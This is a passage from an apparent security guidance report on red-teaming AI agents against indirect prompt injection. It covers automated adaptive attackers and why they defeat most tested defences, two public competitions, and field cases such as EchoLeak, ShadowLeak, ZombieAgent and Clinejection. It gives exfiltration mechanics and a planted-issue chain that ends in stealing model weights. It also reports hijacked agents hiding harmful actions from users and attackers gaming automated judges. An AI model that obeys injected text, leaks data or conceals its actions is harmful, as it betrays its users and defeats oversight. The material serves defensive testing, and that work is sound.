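Most automated attackers repeat the same few steps. Against the email assistant, they might look like this:

1. A language model writes several versions of a malicious email.
2. Software puts each version into a test mailbox and asks the assistant to summarise the new mail.
3. A scoring program gives no points if the assistant ignores the instructions, a few if it opens the document store, and full marks if it sends the salary list to a fake outside address.
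4. The software keeps the versions with the best scores.
5. The language model reads those versions, along with what the assistant did in each case, and writes new ones.

The points for partial progress matter because they show which failed emails came closest to working. If the first 50 emails all fail and the score shows only failure, the attacker has to guess again. Nasr and colleagues therefore gave the attacker the agent's responses, along with a mark from 1 to 10 from another language model.

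The simplest version is a search in which the attacking model never changes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new variants of the attack at a time. The software grouped earlier attempts by length and by how unusual they were, and kept the best in each group so that one early success didn't displace other ideas. Progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 tries.

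A language model can also choose its own attack methods and remember what worked. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that looks up its past successes on the most similar tasks, picks from a set of known techniques, and tries again if the attack fails. It is a jailbreaking tool, since it mostly tests whether coding agents carry out harmful requests from their own users. But the memory would be just as useful for prompt injection, because a technique that worked through a calendar invitation might also work through an email.

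Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacking model after each batch of attempts so that it writes more of the kind of text that scored well. Nasr and colleagues gave their trained attacker five tries per session and 32 sessions per test case. Against one defence, the attacker failed completely at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into an attack that worked.

An attacker with full access to a model's internals can also calculate which wording changes should help. Nasr and colleagues found this less reliable than attacks that simply rewrite the text, because small wording changes can have large, unpredictable effects.

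### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

Seven of the defences can be added to an existing model. Spotlighting marks parts of the text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted content, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. The attack columns cover 80 selected cases,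 and the tries column includes only cases in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Standard attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Median tries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
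| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON look perfect when tested only on the standard attack. PIGuard held up best against the search, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Even against PIGuard, the median successful attack took 46 tries, and an attacker could send that many emails in an afternoon.

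The other five defences did no better. AgentDojo's standard attacks had a reported success rate of 2 per cent against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and the search raised it to 96 per cent. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case the researchers tried. So did Data Sentinel, which tells a model to repeat a secret word and treats the input as hostile if the model doesn't. Two defences against jailbreaks, RPO and Circuit Breakers, failed 98 and 100 per cent of the time respectively.

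These results show that the defences can fail, but give less information about the resources an attack needs. The researchers deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They also left out CaMeL and similar designs, against which the attack would certainly fail in most of the chosen cases. So the study gives more reason to distrust filters and special prompts than to distrust every defence.

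The same researchers ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges based on AgentDojo and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text that the software placed in a tool's output, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls live, and learned at once whether the attack had worked. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest successful entry on each challenge won $200. The organisers did not tell contestants which challenges had a defence, but contestants beat them all.

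Most individual entries still failed, and the success rates are hard to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 per cent of entries succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent with it. The filter can hardly have helped the attackers. More likely, different people attempted the two challenges, or attackers reused what they had learned.

### Attackers that developers build for themselves

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In the main scenario, an attacker uses a malicious email to try to make Gemini send out private information, which is similar to the salary attack on the email assistant.

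The attacker knows neither the private information nor, necessarily, what the user will ask. The attack text therefore has to work in many different conversations. To find such a text, the attacker invents N conversations, each with its own secret, and looks for the wording with the lowest failure rate:

failure rate = conversations in which the secret did not get out ÷ N

The testers then measure success on conversations that the attacker did not practise on. This keeps them from overrating an attack that works on only one mailbox. It also focuses them on attacks that someone could write once and send to thousands of people, which are most likely to matter under the AI Act.

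Shi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack got past many defences that had done well on a fixed test set. More capable models were sometimes easier to hijack because they were better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks. Shi and colleagues report that such training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, but they don't consider it a sufficient defence.

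Outside tests support that caution. The search by Nasr and colleagues beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in every case when the model had no added defence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro later had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in a public competition. Training may still have helped, since a version without it could have done worse, and Google's products have safeguards that these tests left out. But a developer can truthfully report that a new model is harder to attack than the last one even if the new model is still easy to attack.

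OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to target the agent in Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the attacker can test an idea in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns everything the agent did and the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. The attacker can repeat this several times, which gives it an advantage over a criminal who sees only the result.

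In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When she later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it sends her resignation to the chief executive instead. Some of the attacks take tens or hundreds of steps, and OpenAI says the attacker used strategies that its human testers had not found and outside reports had not described. The company trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

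The announcement gives no success rates before and after the update, so readers can't judge how much safer Atlas became. GPT-Red, OpenAI's 2026 attacker, uses the same kind of loop.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan AI, a company that organises red-teaming contests, has run two large competitions with support from AI developers and government institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the second.

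| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Successes ÷ attempts | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

In the first competition, contestants had to make agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 per cent. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8 per cent for indirect attacks and 4.2 per cent for direct ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the scenarios differed and some direct attacks only tried to get the agent to write banned content, but the gap is large enough to justify spending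 more on indirect attacks.

Zou and colleagues calculated the first competition's overall success rate, 12.7 per cent, by dividing the number of successes by the number of user sessions. A contestant could make several attempts in one session, so the success rate per attempt was lower, at about 3.4 per cent (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts).

If 62,000 successes are 12.7 per cent of all sessions, there were roughly 490,000 sessions, with an average of between three and four attempts each. This is an estimate, because the published rate may be an average across models.

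The success rates in the two competitions do not show whether agents became safer over the year, because they were not counted in the same way. The first competition's rate was 12.7 per cent. Dziemian and colleagues reported 3.2 per cent for the second, but they counted every attempt, including those that contestants chose not to submit for judging. Contestants could look at the response to an attack and submit it only if it seemed promising. They submitted about 67,600 attempts, of which 12.8 per cent succeeded, but that rate is not comparable with the first competition's either.

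Success rates in the second competition were lowest against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent of attempts, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent. Contestants still beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was little sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

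The rules favoured the attacker. Contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. The organisers asked companies to switch off their filters, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning. But contestants had to hijack the agent in a single turn instead of building up an attack over several messages. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so a provider can learn more from the competition's design than from its ranking.

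### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

In the second competition, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving a trace in the agent's final reply. A program checked the tool calls, and a language model scored the reply out of ten for concealment and sometimes for other criteria, such as whether it misled the user. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks.

As a result, the published rates understate how often the agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16 per cent of attempts, and about 53 per cent of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the published rate of 8.5 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24 per cent of the harmful actions passed the check on the reply.

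If an email assistant sends a company's salary list to a stranger and then tells the user, the list has still leaked, but the company can respond sooner. A red team should therefore report separately how often the harmful action happened and how often the user would have been unaware of it.

### Attacks that work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and repeated them on all the models. The 44 that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

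A provider that wants a hard test should therefore collect attacks that have beaten the most resistant models, because resistance to attacks developed on a weak model shows very little. The results are also somewhat reassuring, since attacks that criminals practise on a weak model that anyone can download may fail on a stronger product.

Some attacks worked much more widely. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A single contestant contributed all 63 versions of it. Zou and colleagues also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Customers who build on different models from one provider could therefore all be vulnerable to the same malicious email.

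Choosing a more capable model does not reliably improve resistance to these attacks. In the second competition, model family made more difference than capability. The correlation between capability and resistance was weak and could have been due to chance.

Successful attacks did not always work a second time, even on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of them worked again when repeated. A red team that discards a result because one repeat failed will miss real weaknesses.

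Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold a new round every quarter, with new scenarios and current models. They share attack data with the developers of the affected models and give the full set to the British and American government institutes. New scenarios will be essential because developers can train on the old ones.

### Dividing the budget between people and machines

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search program on 29 scenarios. In each scenario at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent of them. The comparison favours people, because hundreds could attempt a scenario and the program had only one run at each. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program.

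People seem to be better at finding new kinds of attack, although the automated attacker OpenAI trained found some that the company's human testers hadn't. Machines are better at coverage, because a program can work through every row of the threat model, whereas contestants choose the targets they like. A program can also repeat the test on the next version with the same number of tries. People can't repeat a test in the same way, because they remember what worked last time and the best of them may have left.

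Costs are harder to compare. The prizes come to about $2.80 per successful attack in the first competition and $4.60 in the second, but these figures exclude staff, platform and computing costs, and many of the successes were variations on one idea. Zou and colleagues put the computing cost of their experiments on transferring attacks between models at around $1,000. Repeating known attacks is therefore cheap, unlike training an attacker such as GPT-Red.

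A provider starting out could spend 50 per cent of its attack budget on its own researchers, 30 per cent on automated attacks and 20 per cent on outsiders. The automated attacks would run on every release, while the researchers would concentrate on new tools, new defences and the parts of the threat model where the automated attacks had failed. After two or three releases, the provider can count how many distinct, serious weaknesses each group found per euro spent and adjust the split.

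A small provider should leave out the trained attacker. A search using a rented language model needs far less preparation, and it broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested it on.

### Why the attacker should know the defence

MELON relies partly on secrecy, because the attacker isn't supposed to know about the second run. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76 per cent of cases when the attacking model had no information about MELON. When the attacking model had full information about how MELON works, it soon found attacks that behaved differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

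Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. Details get out because developers publish papers, employees change jobs, and outsiders can learn a lot about a filter by watching what it blocks. If a defence works only while nobody understands it, the developer can't know how long it will last.

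A red team may have 20 working days, while real attackers have as long as the product is on the market. If testers spend the first 10 days working out how the filter behaves, they have only 10 left to attack it.

The Code of Practice also supports this conclusion. Under Appendix 3.2, a signatory's tests should match the skill of the attackers it realistically expects. Appendix 3.3 requires tests of the mitigations themselves to include adversarial pressure. A fixed test suite alone would hardly meet that requirement, as the results for PIGuard and MELON show.

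For prompt injection, Nasr and colleagues assumed little more computing power than a realistic attacker would have. Their search used at most 800 tries per case, which a criminal could run with a rented language model and an account on the product.

Before each new defence goes live, at least one tester should therefore get its code and any scores it calculates, as well as the usual description and a version of the product with the defence switched off. The engineer who built the defence is a good person to start the attack, as Nasr and colleagues suggest, because the designer often knows where it is weakest. Someone less attached to it should finish the attack. The team should record how many hours and tries the attack took, since a defence that raises the number of tries needed from 13 to several thousand may be worth having even if it eventually fails.

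### When training uses up the test

Successful attacks are useful training material, but a model trained on an attack is likely to resist that attack afterwards, and perhaps no others. If the red team then reports that the old attacks no longer work, this confirms that the training took place but doesn't show that the model resists injection in general.

Retraining the attacker against each new version of the model is better than relying on a fixed collection of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that in earlier work on image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when researchers kept generating new attacks during the training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had used. A model trained for months against one automated attacker may have learned to resist only the kinds of attack that attacker tends to produce, which is why GPT-5.6 Sol's results against GPT-Red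 are open to doubt.

The simplest protection against memorisation is to hold some attacks back from training. The team can set aside a random fifth of its findings, which the training department never sees, and exclude from that set any close variants of attacks used for training. Suppose the attacks in both sets succeed 12 per cent of the time before training. If the rate afterwards is 0.2 per cent for the attacks used in training and 7 per cent for those held back, the model has mostly memorised the attacks it was trained on.

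The held-back set also becomes less useful over time, because engineers learn what is in it and use its results to choose between versions. The provider should therefore keep at least one source of attacks separate from training, such as an outside firm or a second automated attacker built on a different model. Holding attacks back leaves the product slightly less protected, so if one of them is dangerous, the provider should fix the weakness immediately and replace that attack in the test set.

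### When prizes reward the wrong thing

The first Gray Swan competition paid contestants for the number of successes, for speed and for being first. The prizes attracted a lot of effort, but they also rewarded entries that satisfied the judges without doing what the organisers wanted. In one scenario, contestants had to make an agent speak French against its instructions. One contestant asked it to repeat "week-end", which is also a French word, 100 times, and the automated judge accepted the entry.

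In another scenario, contestants had to get the agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin. One told it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated as usual, so the higher price seemed fair. The agent completed the sale without knowingly overcharging.

Automated attackers do the same thing without any prize money. Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ by scoring whether the model produced a particular phrase, and their attacker learned to repeat a string many times so that the model would echo it. This raised the score but revealed almost nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked all their attacks by hand.

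Another drawback of paying per success is that someone who finds a working template can earn more by reusing it than by looking for a new one. The $200 prize for the shortest attack in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues encouraged people to keep improving, but it also favoured short attacks, which real attackers have no reason to prefer.

A provider that runs its own contest or a permanent bug bounty should pay for distinct weaknesses and base the amount on the harm each could cause. It can pay a smaller sum for evidence that a known weakness affects another product. A person should check every large payment. Contestants should be able to appeal, because automated judges also reject attacks that worked. The first competition let contestants appeal to a stronger model and then to staff at the UK AI Security Institute.

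## Evidence from deployed systems

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs. An outsider could email an employee and make Copilot leak confidential files without the employee clicking on anything. The attack, called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), closely resembles the invented salary case, but it worked on a product that thousands of companies used, with its safeguards switched on.

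### How EchoLeak worked

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim Labs' account.

1. The attacker sent an email worded like an ordinary request to its human reader. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot fetched the email along with internal files. Copilot couldn't send mail by itself, so the hidden instructions made it put confidential data into a web address in its answer. Another filter removed outside links, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
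3. The address was for an image, which the employee's program tried to load automatically. She didn't have to click.
4. The program loaded images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so it passed the data to the attacker's server.

The employee would have noticed at most a broken image. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, about four months after the report, and customers didn't have to do anything. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers.

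Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a product in use, but only researchers are known to have taken any data with it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of this kind in the same product, Copilot. In February 2024, a phishing email could make Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user had to click that link, and Microsoft did not fix the flaw until July.

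### Cases from 2026

In January 2026 Miggo Security showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini reveal private meetings. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) explains that the attacker put instructions in the invitation's description, where they did nothing until the user asked about her schedule. Gemini then wrote a summary of her meetings into a new calendar event and gave her a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the new event. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it, but the article doesn't give enough dates to work out how long that took.

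The security firm Varonis found a flaw, named SearchLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search feature. According to The Next Web, one click on a link to a genuine microsoft.com address could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files. The victim didn't have to type a prompt, and tools that check for suspicious web addresses were unlikely to flag Microsoft's own. Microsoft registered the flaw on 4 June 2026, but it is unclear how long the company had known about it.

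A researcher at the security firm Adversa found that a web page could make Grok, xAI's assistant, send out a user's chats. The page contained encrypted instructions and the key to decrypt them, so a filter that scanned the text did not detect them. xAI learned of the flaw in June, but Grok was still leaking data in August, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

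### Demonstrations and real attacks

All of these cases are researchers' demonstrations. They prove that an attack was possible, but they don't show that criminals were using it.

There seems to be no reliable public count of criminal prompt injections. Attackers place injections on real websites, and some attacks have reached developers' build systems and credentials, which the next section covers. But for office assistants, the best-documented cases have no confirmed victims. *BrowseSafe++* collected injections that people had used, but the collection doesn't show how often they work.

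Companies use prompt injection too, as well as researchers and criminals. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending prompts that asked AI agents for local data and their operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had used the prompts to counter abuse. A provider that monitors only for criminal attacks could miss prompts like these.

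### What Measure 3.5 requires

Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to keep monitoring a model after release so that they have enough information to judge whether its systemic risks might have become unacceptable and whether they must update the Model Report. A provider that also runs a product built on the model, such as an email assistant, must monitor the model as part of that product, not only on its own.

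Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, privacy-preserving logging, and monitoring of public forums and known malware. Signatories must take the list into account but don't have to use every method, so bug bounties are optional.

For the email assistant, useful signs of an attack would be a message to an address the user has never written to, a web address containing a long string of data, or a file opened during a task that didn't need it. Customers can't always see these signs. ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, used hidden text in an email to make the tool search the user's Gmail and send data to the attacker. The tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and her company's monitoring might have recorded nothing, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise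 in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and to the chain of thought of both where available. They must publish the criteria for choosing evaluators. The exemption for similarly safe or safer models applies here too. Signatories may train on the inputs or outputs of these tests only with the evaluators' express permission.

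The provider may not retaliate against these evaluators, either in court or by technical means such as closing their accounts, as long as they meet five conditions. They must:

- not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- not deliberately access, change or use confidential user data unlawfully, and if they do access such data, collect only what is necessary, keep it private and delete it as soon as the law allows;
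- not deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security;
- not use findings to threaten anyone, although publishing under an agreed policy and timetable doesn't count as a threat;
- follow the provider's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure must not let the provider delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only when exceptionally necessary, for instance if publication would materially increase the systemic risk. EchoLeak, which predates the Code, took about four months to fix. A provider facing a similar flaw today should plan a temporary measure to use until the full fix is ready, such as switching off images in the assistant's answers.

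The wider trend is towards shorter disclosure deadlines. From January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 calendar days instead of 90 before publishing serious flaws it finds in other people's software, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic's reason is that another AI model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw.

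The ban on retaliation protects independent external evaluators. An amateur who finds a weakness by accident may not qualify as one, so the provider should promise not to retaliate against anyone who follows its bounty rules.

### How to write a bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report weaknesses. Its rules have to distinguish a hijacked agent from a model that has only written something strange, or the staff who check reports will spend most of their time on strange outputs.

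OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty on 25 March that covers prompt injection by third parties. To qualify, an attacker's text must reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the highest payment at $7,500. Researchers must use their own test accounts as the victim accounts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

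Google's AI bounty, which opened in October 2025, probably pays for the harm a prompt injection causes, but not for an injection on its own. SecurityWeek reports that the bounty excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems as content issues. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two injections among the qualifying examples, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Reporters must verify the issue and show a clear threat, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

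| | OpenAI's safety bounty | Google's AI bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Injections that qualify | Those that make a victim's agent cause harm or leak data | Those that cause a rogue action or data theft |
| Excluded | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, and injections that only affect content |
| Proof | Material harm, with clear steps towards a fix | A verified issue and a clear threat |
| Highest listed payment | $7,500 | $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data; $15,000 for stealing data |

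Google's $30,000 maximum presumably includes bonuses. OpenAI's separate security bounty pays far more than its safety bounty. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI raised the base payment for critical flaws in core products to as much as $30,000, and that researchers can earn $172,000 with bonuses in exceptional cases. OpenAI can move reports between the two programmes, so a researcher may earn more by showing that an injection also exposes a conventional security flaw, such as the one involving the Teams service in EchoLeak.

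Google and OpenAI both exclude jailbreaks from their public bug bounties. Google explained in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess, and that duplicate reports are difficult to identify. OpenAI runs occasional private bounties for particular kinds of jailbreak, such as those related to biological risks.

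OpenAI also requires an injection to work at least half the time. This keeps its staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes weaknesses that matter. An email that works once in ten attempts wouldn't qualify, yet a criminal who sends it to 100 similar users can expect about ten successes.

The threshold also needs a stated number of runs. If staff repeat an attack ten times and require five successes, an attack that succeeds half the time will fail the check in about 38 per cent of cases. A provider could test borderline reports 50 times, and pay less for serious weaknesses that can be exploited less reliably. Its own red team should accept findings with a much lower success rate than the bounty requires.

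For the email assistant, the rules could require that a dummy file from one test account reach an outside address the researcher controls. A message from the assistant saying it sent the file would not be enough, because models' reports of their own actions are sometimes false. The provider should group reports by what it has to fix. If ten differently worded emails all get the file out through the same image link, that link is one weakness, although the provider may also want to know that its filter missed all ten.

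Sorting reports is becoming harder. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, duplicate reports are at 15 times their 2023 level because researchers now use AI to find flaws and write reports. Google will also automatically publish most reports that earn $10,000 or more in its main bounty programme, starting with those received in December 2026. It will publish each one at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed. Other providers' red teams can then try the same attacks on their own products.

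### Turning a field case into a test

Several months before SearchLeak, Varonis found Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that also began with a click on a genuine Microsoft link. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). SearchLeak then used a crafted link against the business version. In August Microsoft patched another link-based flaw that Varonis had found, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

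OpenAI similarly fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025, then fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. The Hacker News calls ZombieAgent a variant of ShadowLeak. ZombieAgent could send out data one character at a time, using a ready-made web address for each letter and digit. Fixing a reported attack therefore may not stop its variants.

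Suppose the team behind the email assistant reads about the Gemini invitation, and the assistant can now use a calendar.

1. The team reproduces the attack in its isolated environment. It records the exact version, the number of runs and the number of successes. If the attack fails, the team finds out which safeguard stopped it, and tries again with that safeguard off.
2. It generalises the case. A stranger wrote text that the assistant read, the assistant had access to private data, and it could create something the stranger could see. The calendar is only one example.
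3. It searches for variants by changing one part at a time. The text could come from an attachment or a file name, and the data could leave through a shared document or an automatic reply. An automated attacker can rewrite the wording for each combination.
4. It adds the original and the most different successful variants to the regression set, with enough runs of each to detect a weakness that works only occasionally.

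The regression set should also test each safeguard separately. If Microsoft had only closed the Teams route in EchoLeak, a test of the whole attack would have passed, because no data would have reached the attacker. But the injection filter would still have missed the email and the link filter would still have missed the link, so an attacker could have leaked data again through another approved site that forwarded requests.

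### What field cases leave out

Published cases are a biased sample of the flaws in deployed systems. Researchers prefer famous products and dramatic results, and bounties steer them towards work that pays. A product with no published flaws may be secure, or perhaps nobody has looked for them. The number of reports is also a poor guide to security, since it rises when researchers get better tools, even if the products stay the same.

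Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. In EchoLeak, the instructions told Copilot not to mention the email. Dziemian and colleagues point out that most agents offer a history of their actions, but that it is too long and complex for people to check effectively. A company's statement that it knows of no exploitation is reassuring only if its logs would have recorded an attack and someone searched them.

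Field cases also don't show what share of attacks succeed, because only the attackers know how many malicious emails they have sent. The provider can count only those it recognises, so ten confirmed thefts could come from 20 attempts or from 20 million.

### Why laboratory attacks succeed so often and confirmed victims are so few

Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, yet there are few confirmed large attacks on users of deployed assistants. Both can be true because the number of victims depends on how many attacks criminals attempt, as well as how often those attempts succeed.

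Part of the gap exists because laboratory attackers get help. Dziemian and colleagues gave their contestants details that a real attacker would have to find out, such as the names of the agent's tools. The researchers describe their results as an upper limit on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as a measure of how often real attacks occur. Products also have filters and permission checks that many tests leave out, although EchoLeak got past several.

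Criminals may have easier ways to make money than prompt injection. A fake login page works on people who have no AI assistant, and the criminal doesn't have to guess which tools the victim has connected. That could change quickly as more people let agents handle payments and files.

Researchers may also be finding these flaws before attackers do. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for every customer at once because Copilot runs on its servers, whereas a flaw in software that customers install can remain unpatched for years.

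The remaining possibility is that attacks succeed unnoticed, or that companies notice them and keep quiet. Public evidence can't show how often this happens, but a provider can investigate its own products. Whenever it learns of a new attack, it can search its old logs for the same pattern, as far back as its privacy rules allow. It can also set up decoy mailboxes containing dummy files and see whether anyone tries to steal the files. If the logs contain enough detail and several searches find nothing, the provider has some reason to think that criminals are not yet using those attacks on its customers. It still shouldn't lower its estimate of how vulnerable the product is, because criminals can start using an attack the day it is published.

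## Testing the developer's own agents and infrastructure

A developer's internal agents include coding agents that read bug reports, research agents that read web pages and support agents that read customers' emails. Tests of these agents fit most easily under the Code's security commitment, so the security department should help run them.

### A planted issue, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a provider publishes some of its software on GitHub, where anyone can open an "issue", a public bug report. An engineer asks her coding agent to fix the newest bugs. One issue describes a real bug but also contains instructions for the agent. The agent has broad permissions, though each could have seemed reasonable to the person who granted it.

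| Step | What the attacker could now reach | Control that should stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A stranger opens the issue | Nothing yet | The agent reads only issues that an employee has approved |
| 2. The agent reads the issue | Whatever the agent's tools allow | The agent loses every tool it doesn't need for the bug |
| 3. The agent installs a package that the issue recommends, which runs the attacker's code | Files on the machine, including the engineer's GitHub token | A sandbox with no lasting credentials and a list of approved packages |
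| 4. The code uses the token | Every private repository the engineer can open | A token that works for one repository and expires after the task |
| 5. The code alters a file that the build system uses | Release credentials and the build system's own account | Review by a second person, and separate storage for release builds |
| 6. The build account opens the weight store, because it runs nightly tests on new models | The weights of an unreleased model | A weight store that runs approved tests but never hands over the file |
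| 7. The code sends the weights out | A complete copy outside the company | A limit on outgoing data, with an alarm |

If the team plants the issue and the agent ignores it, the team learns nothing about steps 3 to 7. So the team should also start tests at each later step, as if the earlier controls had failed, which security testers call "assumed breach". For step 3, a tester runs a harmless program in the agent's sandbox and lists what it can read. For step 6, the tester logs in as the build account and requests a dummy file from the weight store.

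One shortcut can defeat several controls, so multiplying the results for each control can understate the risk. If six controls each stopped nine attacks in ten and failed independently, only one attack in a million would get past all of them. But an engineer who is tired of expiring tokens may give her agent a permanent token that covers every repository. If that token can also approve changes, it defeats the controls at both steps 4 and 5.

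The size of the weights helps the defenders at step 7, because a limit on outgoing data slows the theft. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, total one terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second and more than nine days at 10. Such a limit won't stop anyone from stealing a release credential, which is a short piece of text.

### How Cline lost control of a release

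Much of this chain has happened to Cline, which makes an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025 Cline set up an agent to sort the issues in its public repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands.

Cline's mistake was to let its agent share a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse, with the job that published a test version every night (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*). The agent had no permission to change the code, but an attacker who controlled it could put altered files in the cache, and the nightly job would then run them with access to the publishing credentials.

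In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan, who disclosed the flaw, points out that the credentials for test versions could also publish ordinary releases. He tried the injection on a copy of the repository, and the agent followed the injected instructions every time. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, against which contestants in the second Gray Swan competition succeeded in only 0.5 per cent of attempts.

Two differences probably explain much of the gap. Cline's software inserted the issue title directly into the agent's prompt, among its instructions, and Khan's text asked the agent to install a helper program, which is ordinary work for a coding agent. A provider should not assume that a model's low rate in a competition applies to its own internal agents.

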